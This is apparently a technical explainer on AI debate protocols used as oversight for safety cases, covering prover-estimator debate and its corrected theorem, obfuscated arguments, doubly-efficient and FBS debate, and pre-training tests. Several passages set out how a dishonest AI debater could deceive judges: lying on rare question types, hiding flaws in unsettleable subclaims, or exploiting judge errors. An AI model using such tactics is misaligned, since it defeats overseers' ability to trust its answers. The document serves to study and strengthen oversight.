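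An argument can easily be stable without being provable. Irving pointed out, in the comments on the forum post that announced the protocol (Brown-Cohen and Irving 2025, *Prover-Estimator Debate*), that one can rewrite a problem algebraically so that it always has plenty of redundant evidence, but nobody could work out whether the individual pieces were true. Alice needs a stable argument whose parts she also understands.

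### The main theorem

The theorem compares what Alice can earn by being honest with what she can earn by lying. In the completeness half, if her decomposition is provable and *ρ*-stable, an honest strategy earns her at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) on average, whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has. This guarantee applies to all questions except the small share on which either property fails.

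The soundness half is about every possible Alice, including one who builds obfuscated arguments out of subclaims that nobody can settle. For each such Alice there is a Bob, using only moderately more computation than she does, who holds her average reward to at most

(share of questions she answers correctly) × 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) + *η*.

Here *η* is a margin that Bob can make as small as he likes by computing more. If Alice always lies, the main term is zero and she gets at most *η*. This half doesn't need her argument to be stable or provable. If a developer wrongly believes that a set of questions has stable arguments, the protocol will fail to reward honest answers but still won't reward false ones.

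Alice therefore loses reward for every wrong answer, though perhaps not much. Suppose honest play earns 0.13 per debate. If she lies on a tenth of the questions, she loses about 0.013 per debate on average. Bob's margin has to be smaller than that, or she might still get more reward by lying.

### How Bob defeats a flaw he cannot find

Alice might defend the false claim that *N* is prime with ten subclaims, each saying that a different interval contains no factor of *N*. Bob knows from the Miller-Rabin test that *N* is composite, so he gives her claim a probability of zero and she gets no opening reward. He then has to give probabilities for the ten subclaims without knowing which one is false.

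He gives each of them 90% and adds that exactly one is false. These estimates are consistent with his first answer, because *N* isn't prime if one interval contains a factor, so Alice earns no consistency reward. She now has to pick an interval and say whether Bob's estimate for it is too low or too high. Her subclaim is true nine times out of ten, which makes his 90% too low by 10 points, and false the other time, which makes it too high by 90 points. If she always says "too low", she gains 0.1 nine times and loses 0.9 once, for a total of zero. Always saying "too high" also gives a total of zero. She could gain overall only if she knew more than Bob about which interval contains the factor, and she doesn't.

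If she splits the interval again, Bob gives each of the ten smaller intervals 99%, and she does no better. Unlike the honest debater under the old rules, Bob doesn't need to keep following the flaw, because he has already stated how uncertain he is.

Bob's best answer is obvious in this example, but other arguments are less symmetrical, and Alice may have partial knowledge she could exploit. For instance, she might know that subclaims about memory handling are false more often than subclaims about arithmetic. If Bob gave both kinds the same probability, she would gain by picking the right kind and correctly saying whether its probability was too high or too low. The proof therefore has to show that Bob can always find probabilities she can't exploit this way.

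It does so by correcting Bob's estimates step by step. He starts by treating every combination of true and false subclaims as equally likely. If Alice can tell his estimates from the truth, on average over the questions, he has missed a pattern. He shifts his probabilities to remove it, and the process repeats. A standard result about this kind of correction (online gradient descent) limits how many times it can happen before Alice has no useful test left. The limit depends on the number of subclaims and on how small an advantage Bob is willing to leave her, but not on how hard the subclaims are to settle, so Alice gains nothing by making them harder.

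Nobody could carry out this procedure, because each correction requires the true answers to the subclaims. It proves that a good and fairly efficient strategy for Bob exists, but not that ordinary training would find it. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports that small models trained with a version of the protocol did not learn honest play.

The proof also assumes that Bob can draw on everything Alice can. His strategy consists largely of running hers to see which subclaims she would pick and what she would say about them. This assumption is reasonable if both are copies of one model, but Irving said in the forum discussion that it would fail if Alice were a stronger or very different model, since she could know things about the subclaims that Bob didn't. A developer who relies on the theorem should therefore show that the two debaters have the same information and that Alice has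 no reasoning that Bob can't use.

### Why an honest Alice needs stability

Suppose Alice is right and Bob's probability for her claim is too low by *e*. If her argument is *ρ*-stable, Bob can't stay consistent by making only small errors across the subclaims. Either at least one of his probabilities for the subclaims is wrong by *e*/*ρ* or more, or together they imply a noticeably different probability for the main claim and Alice gets a consistency reward.

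Alice knows the answers to the subclaims, so she picks the one where Bob's error is largest. This error may be smaller than the previous one by a factor of *ρ*, but rewards in the next round are larger by the same factor, so it is worth as much to her. This continues until Bob contradicts himself or the judge reaches a claim that Alice can show to be true. Bob's lie reduced her opening reward, but that reward is only 1/*ρ* as large as the first consistency reward, so he loses more than the lie saved him.

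With an unstable argument, Bob can divide his error among subclaims until each share is too small for Alice to catch. Suppose the developer has set *ρ* at 1.5, but Alice's correct argument needs all three of its subclaims in every round. Bob says that her claim is false. To stay consistent, he only has to say that exactly one of the three subclaims is false, with each equally likely to be the false one, which makes him wrong by a third on each. He does the same with whichever subclaim she picks, and is wrong by a ninth on each of the next three. After four splits, his probability for the last claim is too low by only 1/81, and Alice earns 1/81 when the judge finds it true. A stable argument would have earned her about 1/7.6, more than ten times as much.

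Bob says here, as he did against the false claim about *N*, that something in the argument is wrong but he can't tell what. Because the protocol lets him win that way when he is right, it also lets him do well when he is wrong, unless the argument has enough slack to show that he is wrong. This is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that some true answers will lose.

This is also why Beth Barnes, commenting on the 2025 version under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, was impressed by the mathematics but did not think it should change people's minds much about obfuscation. She had always thought the difficulty was telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and the protocol does not settle the physics examples that prompted the original worry. Her objection seems right about those examples. But the theorem still improves on rejecting every suspect argument, because it identifies a class of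 long arguments that a developer doesn't have to ignore in a safety case.

### Two arguments with three subclaims per round

The size of *ρ* greatly affects how much the protocol rewards honesty. For example, two arguments might each have three subclaims per round and a depth of four, giving each 81 endpoints. All their subclaims are true, and the developer sets the protocol's *ρ* to match each argument.

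In the first argument, every claim needs all three of its subclaims, so one failed subclaim overturns it. This makes *ρ* 3, and honest play earns at least 1/3^5, or 1/243. In the second, every claim needs only two of its three subclaims, so two must fail together to overturn it. This makes *ρ* 3/2, and honest play earns at least 1/1.5^5, or about 1/7.6. The guaranteed minimum is about 32 times as high in the second argument, though both arguments are the same size.

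Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that if the honest payoff is 1/*n*, training needs on the order of *n* debates to get a useful signal. That is fewer than ten debates for the majority argument and a few hundred for the argument that needs every part to hold. The theorem still applies to the second argument, but the protocol offers no practical advantage there, because a debater who picked endpoints at random would find a single flaw once in 81 debates on average. A developer should therefore report *ρ* and the depth together, not just state that the arguments are stable.

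The majority argument does so well partly because all its subclaims are true. If one of the three is false in every round, the conclusion still holds, but changing either of the other two would overturn it. *ρ* rises to 2 and the honest payoff falls to 1/32. Alice therefore has a reason to leave out weak evidence even when her conclusion would hold without it.

Fragility matters less in a short argument. If the claims that need all three subclaims are split only once, honest play earns 1/9, which is close to what the majority argument earns at depth four. One commenter in the forum discussion made this point, writing that stability and compactness trade off against each other. A three-part argument that a judge can check after one split may be a better candidate for a safety case than a much more redundant one that takes ten splits.

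### What Bob's estimates cost

A developer could shorten debates by putting more subclaims in each round, but under the theorem Bob would then need much more computation, because he has to consider every combination of true and false answers. Three subclaims have 8 combinations, ten have 1,024 and twenty have about a million. In the 2026 proof, the computation Bob needs for *q* subclaims grows in proportion to *q* × 2^(3*q*), so each extra subclaim multiplies it by more than eight. Compared with three subclaims, five require about a hundred times as much computation and ten require about seven million times as much.

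A single round could not handle all twenty drug trials. Alice would have to group them and argue about the groups first, which adds rounds, and each added round divides the honest payoff by *ρ* again. The theorem therefore suits arguments with few subclaims at each level and few levels.

Fragile arguments also require more computation from Bob. He has to keep Alice's reward for lying well below her reward for honesty, and his computation grows with the inverse square of the margin he leaves her. In the three-subclaim comparison, the reward for honesty is 32 times smaller for the fragile argument, so Bob's margin must also be 32 times smaller, which takes about a thousand times more computation.

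These figures come from a proof that covers every possible Alice, and a real Bob might manage with much less. A language model can say that a piece of code probably has a bug without first listing all the combinations of answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether Bob needs to work this hard. Until someone settles that, a developer can cite the theorem for debates with a handful of subclaims per round, but would need other evidence for debates with dozens.

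### The error in the 2025 theorem

The theorem that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras first published in 2025 was wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and joined the paper as authors, and the corrected version is dated July 2026. According to a footnote in the paper, the error came from the definition of stability. The old definition was based on small changes in the conditional probabilities of subclaims, and the new one uses their marginal probabilities instead.

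The marginal probability of a subclaim is the overall probability that it is true. Its conditional probability is the probability that it is true given the answers to earlier subclaims. The difference matters when Bob's errors occur together. For example, three subclaims might all be true, with any two enough to establish the main claim, and Bob might be wrong by at most 1% about each.

Under the old 2025 definition, Bob can give each subclaim at most a 1% chance of being false, even after another has turned out false. Two failures are then very unlikely, and the conclusion fails only about 0.03% of the time. Under the new definition, Bob gives each subclaim a 1% chance of being false overall, but he may say that whenever one fails, another fails too. The conclusion can then fail 1.5% of the time, fifty times as often. The old definition did not allow for linked errors like these, so it made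 arguments look more robust than they were.

The correction also changes the meaning of *ρ*. In the 2025 version, *ρ* was less than 1 because errors had to shrink from the subclaims to the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and Irving gave the example of an argument in which 90% confidence in each subclaim should give about 95% confidence in the main claim. In the corrected version, errors may grow, and *ρ* is at least 1 for any argument that can be overturned at all. A developer who put a value of 0.5 from the older literature into the new formula would get a meaningless result.

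The older version also included a result that any argument could be made stable given enough independent evidence for each basic claim. That result used the old definition, so a developer can't assume it still holds. Independent evidence still helps, but no amount of it can bring the new *ρ* below 1. The 2025 forum post describes the older account, and Guan and Hou still list it among the protocol's assumptions in 2026.

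This is a reason to treat a proof in a safety case as evidence that could be mistaken. If a developer had cited the 2025 theorem, the claim that debate approximates the full debate tree would have depended for about a year on a result that was false as stated. No one is known to have deployed a system on that basis. But the sketch by Buhl and colleagues calls for such a proof, and a reviewer who checked only that a published theorem existed would have missed the problem.

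A developer should say which version of the theorem it relies on, state the theorem's definitions in the safety case and list which safety-case claims would fail if the theorem were wrong. Mathematicians who didn't write the paper should check it. A machine-checked proof would confirm that the conclusion follows from the definitions, but someone would still have to decide whether the definition of stability fits the arguments that the debaters make. The developer should also make sure that the protocol used in training matches the corrected paper, since a system trained under the 2025 rules may not get the rewards that the 2026 theorem describes.

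The outcome is moderately reassuring about the theorem, because three outside researchers examined it closely enough to find the mistake and a usable result remained. But the correction is only a few months old as of October 2026, so researchers have had less time to check the new version than they had with the old one.

### A guarantee about averages

The corrected theorem is about average rewards over a whole distribution of questions, so it does not guarantee that the judge can tell who is right in any particular debate. Suppose Bob's margin *η* is 0.001. Alice could lie on five questions in a thousand and gain an average of 0.2 on each, because this raises her average reward over all thousand by only 0.001. If those five questions have something in common, such as a rare kind of bug that Bob misjudges, the theorem does not rule out Alice getting away with the same lie every time it comes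 up.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues think some limit of this sort is unavoidable, though they have not proved it. They model training as a game in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then chooses his best response to it. They show that if nearly all questions have stable, provable arguments, Alice answers all but a small fraction of the questions correctly at any approximate equilibrium of this game. The share of questions that must have such arguments is high enough to make this a demanding condition. Bob's strategy is built by studying a fixed Alice, so training has to let him catch up each time she changes.

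This is the kind of claim that the safety case by Buhl and colleagues needs, a low error rate in a low-stakes deployment. But it holds only for the distribution of questions used in training. If staff begin to ask the research agent about a new type of experiment, Bob's estimates may have gaps there that Alice can exploit, and his good record on the old questions is no evidence against such gaps. The company would have to retrain on the new questions, and show that they too have stable arguments, before the theorem applied to the answers.

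## Choosing a protocol for arguments that are not stable

Many useful arguments fail if any one of their claims is wrong. Suppose a company asks whether a code library's documentation is entirely accurate. The library has 400 functions, each with an entry describing what it does, and one wrong entry makes the answer no. The stability parameter *ρ* is therefore 400. Sorting the entries into twenty groups of twenty lowers *ρ* to 20 but adds a second round, and prover-estimator debate then guarantees an honest prover a reward of only 1/8,000 per debate.

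Anyone with enough time could answer the question by checking the entries one by one, and other protocols can take advantage of this. Which one to choose depends mainly on whether a debater can write out the complete argument and how confidently people or machines can judge its steps.

### Writing out the complete argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras propose a protocol in which one debater writes out the whole argument before the other replies. The name refers to two limits on effort. An honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and the judge needs far less. Alice again makes the argument, but Bob now looks for a mistake in it instead of estimating probabilities. A debate about the documentation could go like this:

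1. The developer fixes instructions for checking an entry, such as finding the line that produces the function's result and comparing it with the description.
2. Alice answers that the documentation is accurate, and writes down the outcome of every instruction for every entry. At ten steps per entry, this makes 4,000 steps.
3. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
4. The judge looks at that step alone. If it is wrong, Bob wins, and otherwise Alice does.

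Bob can find a mistake because a person could judge each step, and he knows what a person would say. He goes through the 4,000 steps until he reaches the wrong one, which takes him about as long as Alice took to write them.

In recursive debate, Alice can rely on subclaims that neither debater can settle, because she only has to justify the one that Bob picks. Ten short statements about intervals were enough to defend the false claim that *N* is prime. In doubly-efficient debate, she would have to write out a trial division for every possible factor, about 10^308 of them for a number of 617 digits, so she can't make the argument. Her opponent can show that *N* is composite by writing out a Miller-Rabin test, which takes a few thousand operations on large numbers.

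Recursion is harmless when the debaters have already worked out all the answers. The paper also describes a version in which Alice states what a long computation had produced by its midpoint, and Bob can correctly pick the half that contains a mistake because he has run the computation himself.

For an argument of *T* steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to *T* log *T*, while the judge answers a fixed number of questions however long the argument is. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. This result doesn't require the argument to be stable, so it covers the documentation and other arguments in which every step has to be right.

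The plan is for the debate to continue after training, but without people. The company trusts Alice's answer as long as Bob does not object to any step.

### Steps that people are unsure about

This result assumes that a person would give one definite and correct answer about each step. People can usually give such an answer about whether an entry matches its function, but they may not be able to about whether it would mislead a new user. If judges consistently get one step in a thousand wrong, they will misjudge four of the 4,000 steps. A dishonest Bob can defeat a correct argument by pointing to one of these steps, and a dishonest Alice can try to put her false step where judges will approve it.

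A second version of the protocol handles judgements that vary from person to person. The paper's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. For each study, Alice predicts how likely a person is to say it has a clear methodological flaw, for example 75%. The debaters then generate a random number together, so that neither controls it, and use it to decide whether the argument continues as if the study were flawed. If Bob thinks 75% is wrong, he stops the debate and the judge puts the question to a sample of raters. Alice wins if about 75% of them say the study has a clear flaw.

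This protocol also depends on a form of stability, because small errors in Alice's predictions can add up. The theorem includes a number *K* that limits their effect. If every prediction is within one percentage point of the truth, the probability of the conclusion is within *K* points. The number of ratings grows with *K*², so the protocol saves human effort only if *K* is well below the square root of the number of steps. All 400 entries in the documentation have to be right, so *K* is about 400 and *K*² is about 160,000. Having people read the 400 entries would be much less work.

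The protocol's constants are also large. As printed, it requires about 20 million ratings to settle one disputed step, even when *K* is 1. A working system would presumably use far fewer, but then its developer couldn't cite the theorem as it stands. Doubly-efficient debate is therefore a good choice for fragile arguments only where judges agree almost perfectly about each step.

### Arguments too long to write out

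Some arguments are too long for anyone to write out in full. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2024), in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, point out that a model may answer a question quickly with heuristics it learned in training, while an argument for the same answer that a person could follow might be as long as the training data.

Recursion would save a lot of work here. If the model's own reasoning has 1,000 steps, and each takes another 1,000 steps to explain to a person, writing out everything takes a million steps. A debate that expands only the disputed step takes 2,000.

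This saving makes obfuscation possible again, because Alice can fill in answers to steps that neither debater can settle. Bob may then have to expand all 1,000 steps to find a false answer.

Brown-Cohen and Irving explored a way for Bob to expose this kind of bluff. He makes up a similar question whose answer he secretly knows and asks a fresh copy of Alice. For *N*, he could multiply two primes he chose and ask which interval contains a factor. If the copy can't answer, Alice evidently can't judge such intervals, and there is no reason to believe her claims about *N*.

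The idea depends on Bob being able to make up solved questions that look like the real ones. The authors' counterexample is the proof-of-work puzzle, in which the solver is given a random string and must find a second string that makes a cryptographic function produce a required output. Making up a solved puzzle is as hard as solving one. A reader of the post objected that the copy of Alice could answer "I don't know". The reply was that this would count against her only if the two questions were known to be about equally hard, and that the authors did not know how to make the protocol work.

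### Why human judgement has to be a black box

These protocols have to treat human judgement as a black box. A developer can ask someone whether an entry is misleading, but can't write down the rule that produces the answer. Computer scientists call such a source of answers an oracle. A theorem relativises if it stays true whatever oracle the parties can consult.

Some famous theorems do not relativise, including a 1992 result that a single untrusted prover, with no opponent, can convince a weak verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. The proof turns the problem into statements about polynomials, which the verifier tests at random numbers. If a step in the problem is a human judgement about a documentation entry, the verifier would have to ask the person about a number that corresponds to no entry, and the person could not answer. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*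 notes that this theorem becomes false once the parties can consult a black box.

Competition between two debaters avoids this problem, because the judge only has to answer a real question that comes up in the debate. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) quotes the view of UK AISI's alignment team that results about such protocols must relativise to be relevant to AI safety.

A reviewer can quickly test a theorem in a safety case by checking whether its proof needs an explicit formula for what the judge thinks. If it does, the theorem doesn't apply to human judges. Passing this test isn't enough, because the 2018 theorem on debate passes it but still assumes debaters who can find any flaw.

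### Leaving the mathematics to a proof checker

Mathematical subclaims don't depend on human judgement, so a developer can take them out of the debate and verify them with Lean, a program that checks every line of a formal proof. In a debate, one false lemma (intermediate result) among hundreds would be hard to find, but Lean can confirm a theorem however many lemmas its proof contains. Checking takes some computing time, but it doesn't require an opponent or a person to read the lemmas.

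For example, a paper might contain an argument that a monitoring method will catch a certain kind of sabotage. The argument uses twenty lemmas, all necessary, and an assumption about the company's logs. Three tests support the assumption, and any two would be enough. If a debate has to cover all of this in one split, *ρ* is 21.5. If Lean checks the lemmas, the debate only has to cover the evidence about the logs, and *ρ* falls to 1.5.

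Someone still has to judge whether the formal theorem matches the paper's claim. This judgment also has to be right, so *ρ* goes back up to 2.5. But a theorem is usually much shorter than its proof, and people can read it closely.

The doubly-efficient debate paper has a mild version of this problem. Its main theorem has a Lean proof, but the formal version uses different constants and a different source of randomness from the printed protocol. A developer who relied on the Lean proof would have to train with the formal version or show that the differences don't matter.

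The split also makes one assumption behind prover-estimator debate more realistic. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, points out that most real arguments contain at least one fragile step. For instance, a debater might first have to spell out what a vague question means, and a mistake there could invalidate the rest of the argument. The theorems treat such steps as known to everyone, including the estimator, which is unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. Once Lean has accepted a lemma, both debaters know it is true, though interpreting the question still requires judgement.

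### Putting a price on sensitivity

For uncertain evidence, there is now a simpler alternative to prover-estimator debate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) sets out the protocol's rules and proves what they guarantee. Three of the paper's four authors also found the error in the 2025 theorem on prover-estimator debate.

Their measure of difficulty is fractional block sensitivity (FBS), which *ρ* also stands for in the corrected theorem. In the new protocol, if Alice lies about her conclusion, she must also give enough false answers about the subclaims to change it. Bob wants to pick one of those false answers without knowing which answers are false. If he chooses at random with the best possible weights, his guaranteed chance of picking one is 1/*ρ*.

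In the paper's example, a statistical assumption is justified if most published papers on the subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them do. If the assumption is unjustified, at least 17 of those 66 answers are false. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he will find a false answer about a quarter of the time, so *ρ* is about 4. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the assumption, a single false answer could change the result, so *ρ* is 50.

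The developer sets a limit on *ρ* and a number of rounds, *d*. Alice answers the main question, and each round then has three steps:

1. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims and answers yes or no to each. Her answers have to imply the answer she has already given to the current claim.
2. Bob calculates *ρ* for these answers. If it is above the limit, Alice loses at once.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, using the weights from his calculation, and the debate moves on to that subclaim.

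After the last round, a judge decides the remaining subclaim, and Alice wins if she answered it correctly.

An honest Alice always wins if she can answer every subclaim and keep every split within the limit. If her first answer is false, she loses with probability at least 1/*ρ*^*d*, whatever she does. This is because when her answer to a claim is false, some of her answers to its subclaims are also false, and Bob picks one of those with probability at least 1/*ρ*. The same applies in every round until the judge sees a false answer.

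Alice gains nothing by choosing subclaims that are hard to settle, because Bob never tries to settle them. He only has to understand how they combine, which can still take a lot of computation when there are many subclaims. For a simple rule such as a majority vote, though, he can use a short formula.

The protocol still requires stability. It covers the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, and the number of debates it needs grows with sensitivity. Suppose each claim has three subclaims and the debate lasts four rounds. If any two subclaims are enough to establish a claim, a false answer loses at least one debate in five, and 14 debates will expose it with 95% confidence. If all three are necessary, it may lose only one debate in 81, and the same confidence takes about 240 debates. For the documentation, with *ρ* at 400 and a single round, it takes about 1,200 debates, each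 ending in a human judgement, and people could read all 400 entries three times with the same effort.

The new protocol has two advantages for stable arguments. The theorem covers each question separately, so Alice can't lie about a rare kind of bug and make up for it with honest answers to other questions. Bob also uses the same strategy against every Alice, so he doesn't have to adapt when she changes. The authors expect this to make training more stable, but they ran no experiments, and others have had little time to check the proofs.

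### Whether another protocol could avoid the price

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. If every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least *ρ*, checking the argument takes on the order of *ρ*^*d* questions to the oracle.

The new bound is compatible with doubly-efficient debate, in which the judge checks one step out of 4,000, because it counts Bob's predictions of what a person would say as well as the judge's answers. Bob makes thousands of predictions about the documentation, which is feasible for a model. But with *q* subclaims per claim and *d* rounds, he would need *q*^*d* predictions, which Li and colleagues consider infeasible in most cases.

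The bound applies to one argument whose endpoints are all different questions. Someone may still find a better argument for the same conclusion, such as the one the Miller-Rabin test provides for *N*.

Removing the second debater doesn't solve the problem either. Chen and colleagues present single-prover protocols that work with black-box judgement, but most of them require the conclusion to hold despite errors in a small fraction of the answers. If it holds despite errors in 1% of them, the verifier has to ask on the order of 100 questions. If it can't tolerate such errors, the verifier might have to check every answer, and Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no single-prover protocol can cover all computations with a black box. Their remaining protocol doesn't require this tolerance, but the oracle has to be a simple kind of polynomial. A database can be put in that form, but nobody knows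 how to do the same for human judgement.

Adding redundancy might make a fragile argument stable, much as error-correcting codes let a computer give the right result even when some of its parts fail. UK AISI lists as an open problem whether theorems comparable to those for error-correcting codes hold for arguments in ordinary language.

Asking for three reviews of each entry and accepting the majority view doesn't work for the documentation. It would protect against an occasional careless review, but all 400 entries would still have to be right, and a dishonest debater would need only two false reviews out of 1,200 to hide a wrong entry. The extra reviews would therefore raise *ρ* from 400 to 600.

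### How much the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) instead measures a problem's debate query complexity, which is the smallest number of bits that a judge has to look at, in the question and the debate together, to be sure of the right answer.

If a circuit of *s* simple logical operations can compute the answer, the judge needs to read at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, or about 23 for a million operations. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob names one that he disputes, which takes 20 of those bits. The judge reads that name, the disputed result and the operation's two inputs, and checks whether the result follows from the inputs. This is in effect the documentation debate with the judge's reading counted in bits.

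The paper's main result is much broader and covers any problem that debate can settle efficiently. For each such problem, there is a debate in which the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the size of the question.

However, the definition gives both debaters unlimited computing power and doesn't count their work. Such debaters can find any flaw, so obfuscated arguments don't exist in this setting. A developer therefore can't use the general result as evidence that real models would win honest debates. The circuit result is more useful, because neither debater has to do much more than run the circuit. It suggests that when an argument is short enough to write out and its steps are clear, the judge's reading time is unlikely to be the bottleneck.

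### Matching the protocol to the argument

A developer can use several of these protocols in one safety case, but should say which questions each one covers, because the protocols rest on different assumptions. Doubly-efficient debate suits the documentation where the entries are plain matters of fact, and automatic tests can handle some of the steps. Prover-estimator or FBS debate suits an argument from many studies if the conclusion would still hold even if several of the studies were wrong. If an argument is fragile, uncertain and too long to write out, none of these protocols rewards honest answers without an unreasonable amount of work. The developer should leave such questions out of scope unless someone finds a better argument for the answer.

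| Protocol | Arguments it covers | What the debaters must know | What Alice writes out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prover-estimator debate | Stable arguments, on average over the training questions | Alice knows the answer to every subclaim, and Bob can draw on everything she knows | The subclaims along one path | Honest reward may be as low as 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), and Bob's computation grows steeply with the number of subclaims |
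| Doubly-efficient debate, definite judgements | Any argument short enough to write out, stable or not | What a person would say about each step | Every step | Both debaters work through every step, and the judge checks one |
| Doubly-efficient debate, uncertain judgements | Arguments short enough to write out, with a small *K* | How likely people are to agree with each step | Every step, with probabilities | Human ratings grow with *K*² |
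| Machine-checked proof | Mathematical claims, stable or not | How to state and prove the claim formally | The full formal proof | Computing time, and a human check that the theorem matches the claim |
| FBS debate | Stable arguments, question by question | Alice knows the answer to every subclaim, and Bob knows how they combine | The subclaims along one path, with yes-or-no answers | On the order of *ρ*^*d* debates to expose a false answer |
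| Debate with unlimited debaters (the general query-complexity result) | Any problem that efficient debate can settle in principle | How to find any flaw, however hard | A transcript that may be long | The judge reads few bits, but the debaters' work may be impossible in practice |

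## Testing whether a set of questions qualifies

A developer who trains a system with prover-estimator or FBS debate has to show that the questions in scope have stable arguments whose parts the model understands. There appears to be no published method for showing this with real research questions. The procedure described here, which nobody has yet tried as a whole, turns the theorems' conditions and some worries researchers have raised about them into four tests to run before training.

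The developer tests how far a few wrong subclaims move the conclusion, whether the model can answer every subclaim, whether the evidence is independent, and whether judges are accurate on the final subclaims. Overestimating the conclusion's stability or the model's understanding only makes the system less useful. But debate can reward false answers if the judges are often wrong or the evidence shares a flaw that nobody listed.

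### Collecting questions and arguments

The sample should consist of questions that staff have asked the research agent or would ask it. Benchmark questions are a poor substitute because people usually choose them for having clear answers. The model breaks each question into subclaims, and keeps splitting those until it reaches claims that a person could judge. For a sample, the developer can expand the whole argument. With five subclaims per claim and four rounds of splitting, the model splits 156 claims and ends with 625 that need no further splitting, which is manageable for a model.

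The developer should make several attempts at each question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require only that Alice can find one stable argument, since training would teach her to use it. Beth Barnes, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's forum post, thought the debaters in the physics experiments might have used the wrong tactics and could have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence. A question should therefore fail only if none of the attempts produces a suitable argument. The developer should fix the number of attempts in advance, because otherwise it could keep trying until one passes by luck.

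One useful early test is whether the subclaims are relevant to the claim. When Guan and Hou trained small models on prover-estimator debates about reading comprehension, the subclaims drifted away from the claims they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou advise collecting arguments by prompting alone, before any training, and measuring how well each set of subclaims fits the claim above it.

The theorem on equilibria indicates roughly how large the sample must be. It guarantees that Alice answers more than 95% of questions correctly only if the share of questions without a stable argument is at most 0.01/*ρ*^(*d*+1), and the same limit applies to questions without a provable one. With *ρ* at 1.5 and a depth of four, the limit is 0.13%. A developer who found no failures would have to test about 2,300 questions to be 95% confident of meeting it. With *ρ* at 3, it would take about 73,000.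 If 200 questions produce no failures, the developer can be 95% confident only that at least 98.5% of questions have suitable arguments. Honest answers would then usually earn their reward, but the theorem would not guarantee a low error rate.

### How far a few wrong subclaims move the conclusion

In an ordinary-language argument, the rule connecting the subclaims to the conclusion is not written down. The developer can recover it by marking some subclaims as false and asking people whether the conclusion still follows. Five subclaims have only 32 combinations of true and false, so the developer can try them all.

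The developer then lists every group of subclaims whose reversal would overturn the conclusion and gives each group a weight. The weights of the groups containing any one subclaim can't add up to more than 1. The largest total weight possible under this rule is the fractional block sensitivity, which equals *ρ*. For example, suppose a conclusion requires at least two of three subclaims to be true, and all three are. Reversing any pair overturns the conclusion. Each subclaim belongs to two pairs, so each pair can have a weight of 1/2, and *ρ* is 1.5. Standard optimization software can solve larger cases. The reversals have to start from the correct answers, so the test works best on questions that are already settled.

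This *ρ* has to hold at every claim a debate might reach, so one bad split can spoil an argument. Suppose a *ρ* of 1.5 works everywhere except at one claim, which needs all five of its subclaims. If the developer raises the protocol's *ρ* to 5 to accommodate that claim, the guaranteed reward at depth four falls from about 1/7.6 to 1/3,125. It would be better for the model to find another way to argue for that claim.

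A commenter in the forum discussion gave "Is the largest human male?" as an example of an unstable question. Suppose Alice argues from an estimate of how often a randomly chosen man is larger than a randomly chosen woman. Among billions of people, a small difference between the averages has a large effect at the extremes, so a small error in her estimate can greatly change her conclusion. If sizes follow a bell curve with the same spread for both sexes, raising the estimate from 45% to 55% raises the probability that the largest person is a man from about 25% to about 75%.

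Alice might still have a stable argument for the same answer, such as one based on measurements of the largest known people. The developer should therefore record both which questions and which arguments passed the test.

### Whether the model can answer every subclaim

The definition of a provable decomposition requires Alice to have the correct answer to every subclaim that could come up. An argument with five subclaims per claim and four rounds has 780 subclaims. If a model gets each one right 99.9% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all 780 right for only 46% of questions. Real debates can probably tolerate a few mistakes, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

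To test whether a set of questions qualifies, the developer can ask fresh copies of the model about individual subclaims, without showing them the rest of the argument, and compare their replies with known answers. In AI research, these answers can come from code that someone later ran or bugs that someone later found. The developer can't rely on the model's confidence instead, since the model may be confident and wrong.

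Barnes's comments suggest a more direct test for obfuscation. She distinguished arguments in which the debaters could easily tell which branch a flaw would be in from arguments in which they couldn't. A developer can write arguments for false conclusions, each with a flaw in a known place, and ask the model whether the conclusion is false and which branch contains the flaw. If the model recognizes 95% of the conclusions as false but picks the right branch out of five only 20% of the time, it is guessing the location. A dishonest debater could exploit this weakness. Flaws written by the developer may be easier to find than those written by a model trained to win debates, so another copy of the model should also try to write some.

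Some knowledge will fail this test however capable the model is. Barnes mentioned Paul Christiano's example of unsupervised translation, in which a model learns to translate between two languages without seeing any translated texts. The model may translate a sentence correctly but have no short argument that would show this to someone who can't read the language. She thought such cases might be relatively rare.

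Prover-estimator debate also requires Bob to know what Alice knows. To estimate uncertainty, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having both models read an argument step by step and judge whether each claim seems true, then comparing their probabilities. This comparison could also reveal kinds of claims on which Alice is consistently better than Bob, where the soundness guarantee may not hold.

### Whether the evidence is independent

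The corrected theorem does not require Bob's errors to be independent. Independence still matters because the rule that connects the subclaims to the conclusion may leave out a weakness the subclaims share. If nine experiments used the same faulty evaluation script, all nine reports may describe their results accurately and the conclusion may still be false. Both debaters and the judge could accept the argument.

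For each piece of evidence, the developer should list the data, code, models and people it relies on. Each item whose failure alone could overturn the conclusion should become a separate subclaim, which adds 1 to *ρ*. An argument that looked stable may fail the first test once the developer counts these subclaims.

Past mistakes help show whether the developer's list of shared causes of error is complete. If two kinds of finding are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both should be wrong about 1% of the time. If both have turned out wrong in 6% of past cases, the errors probably share a cause the developer has missed.

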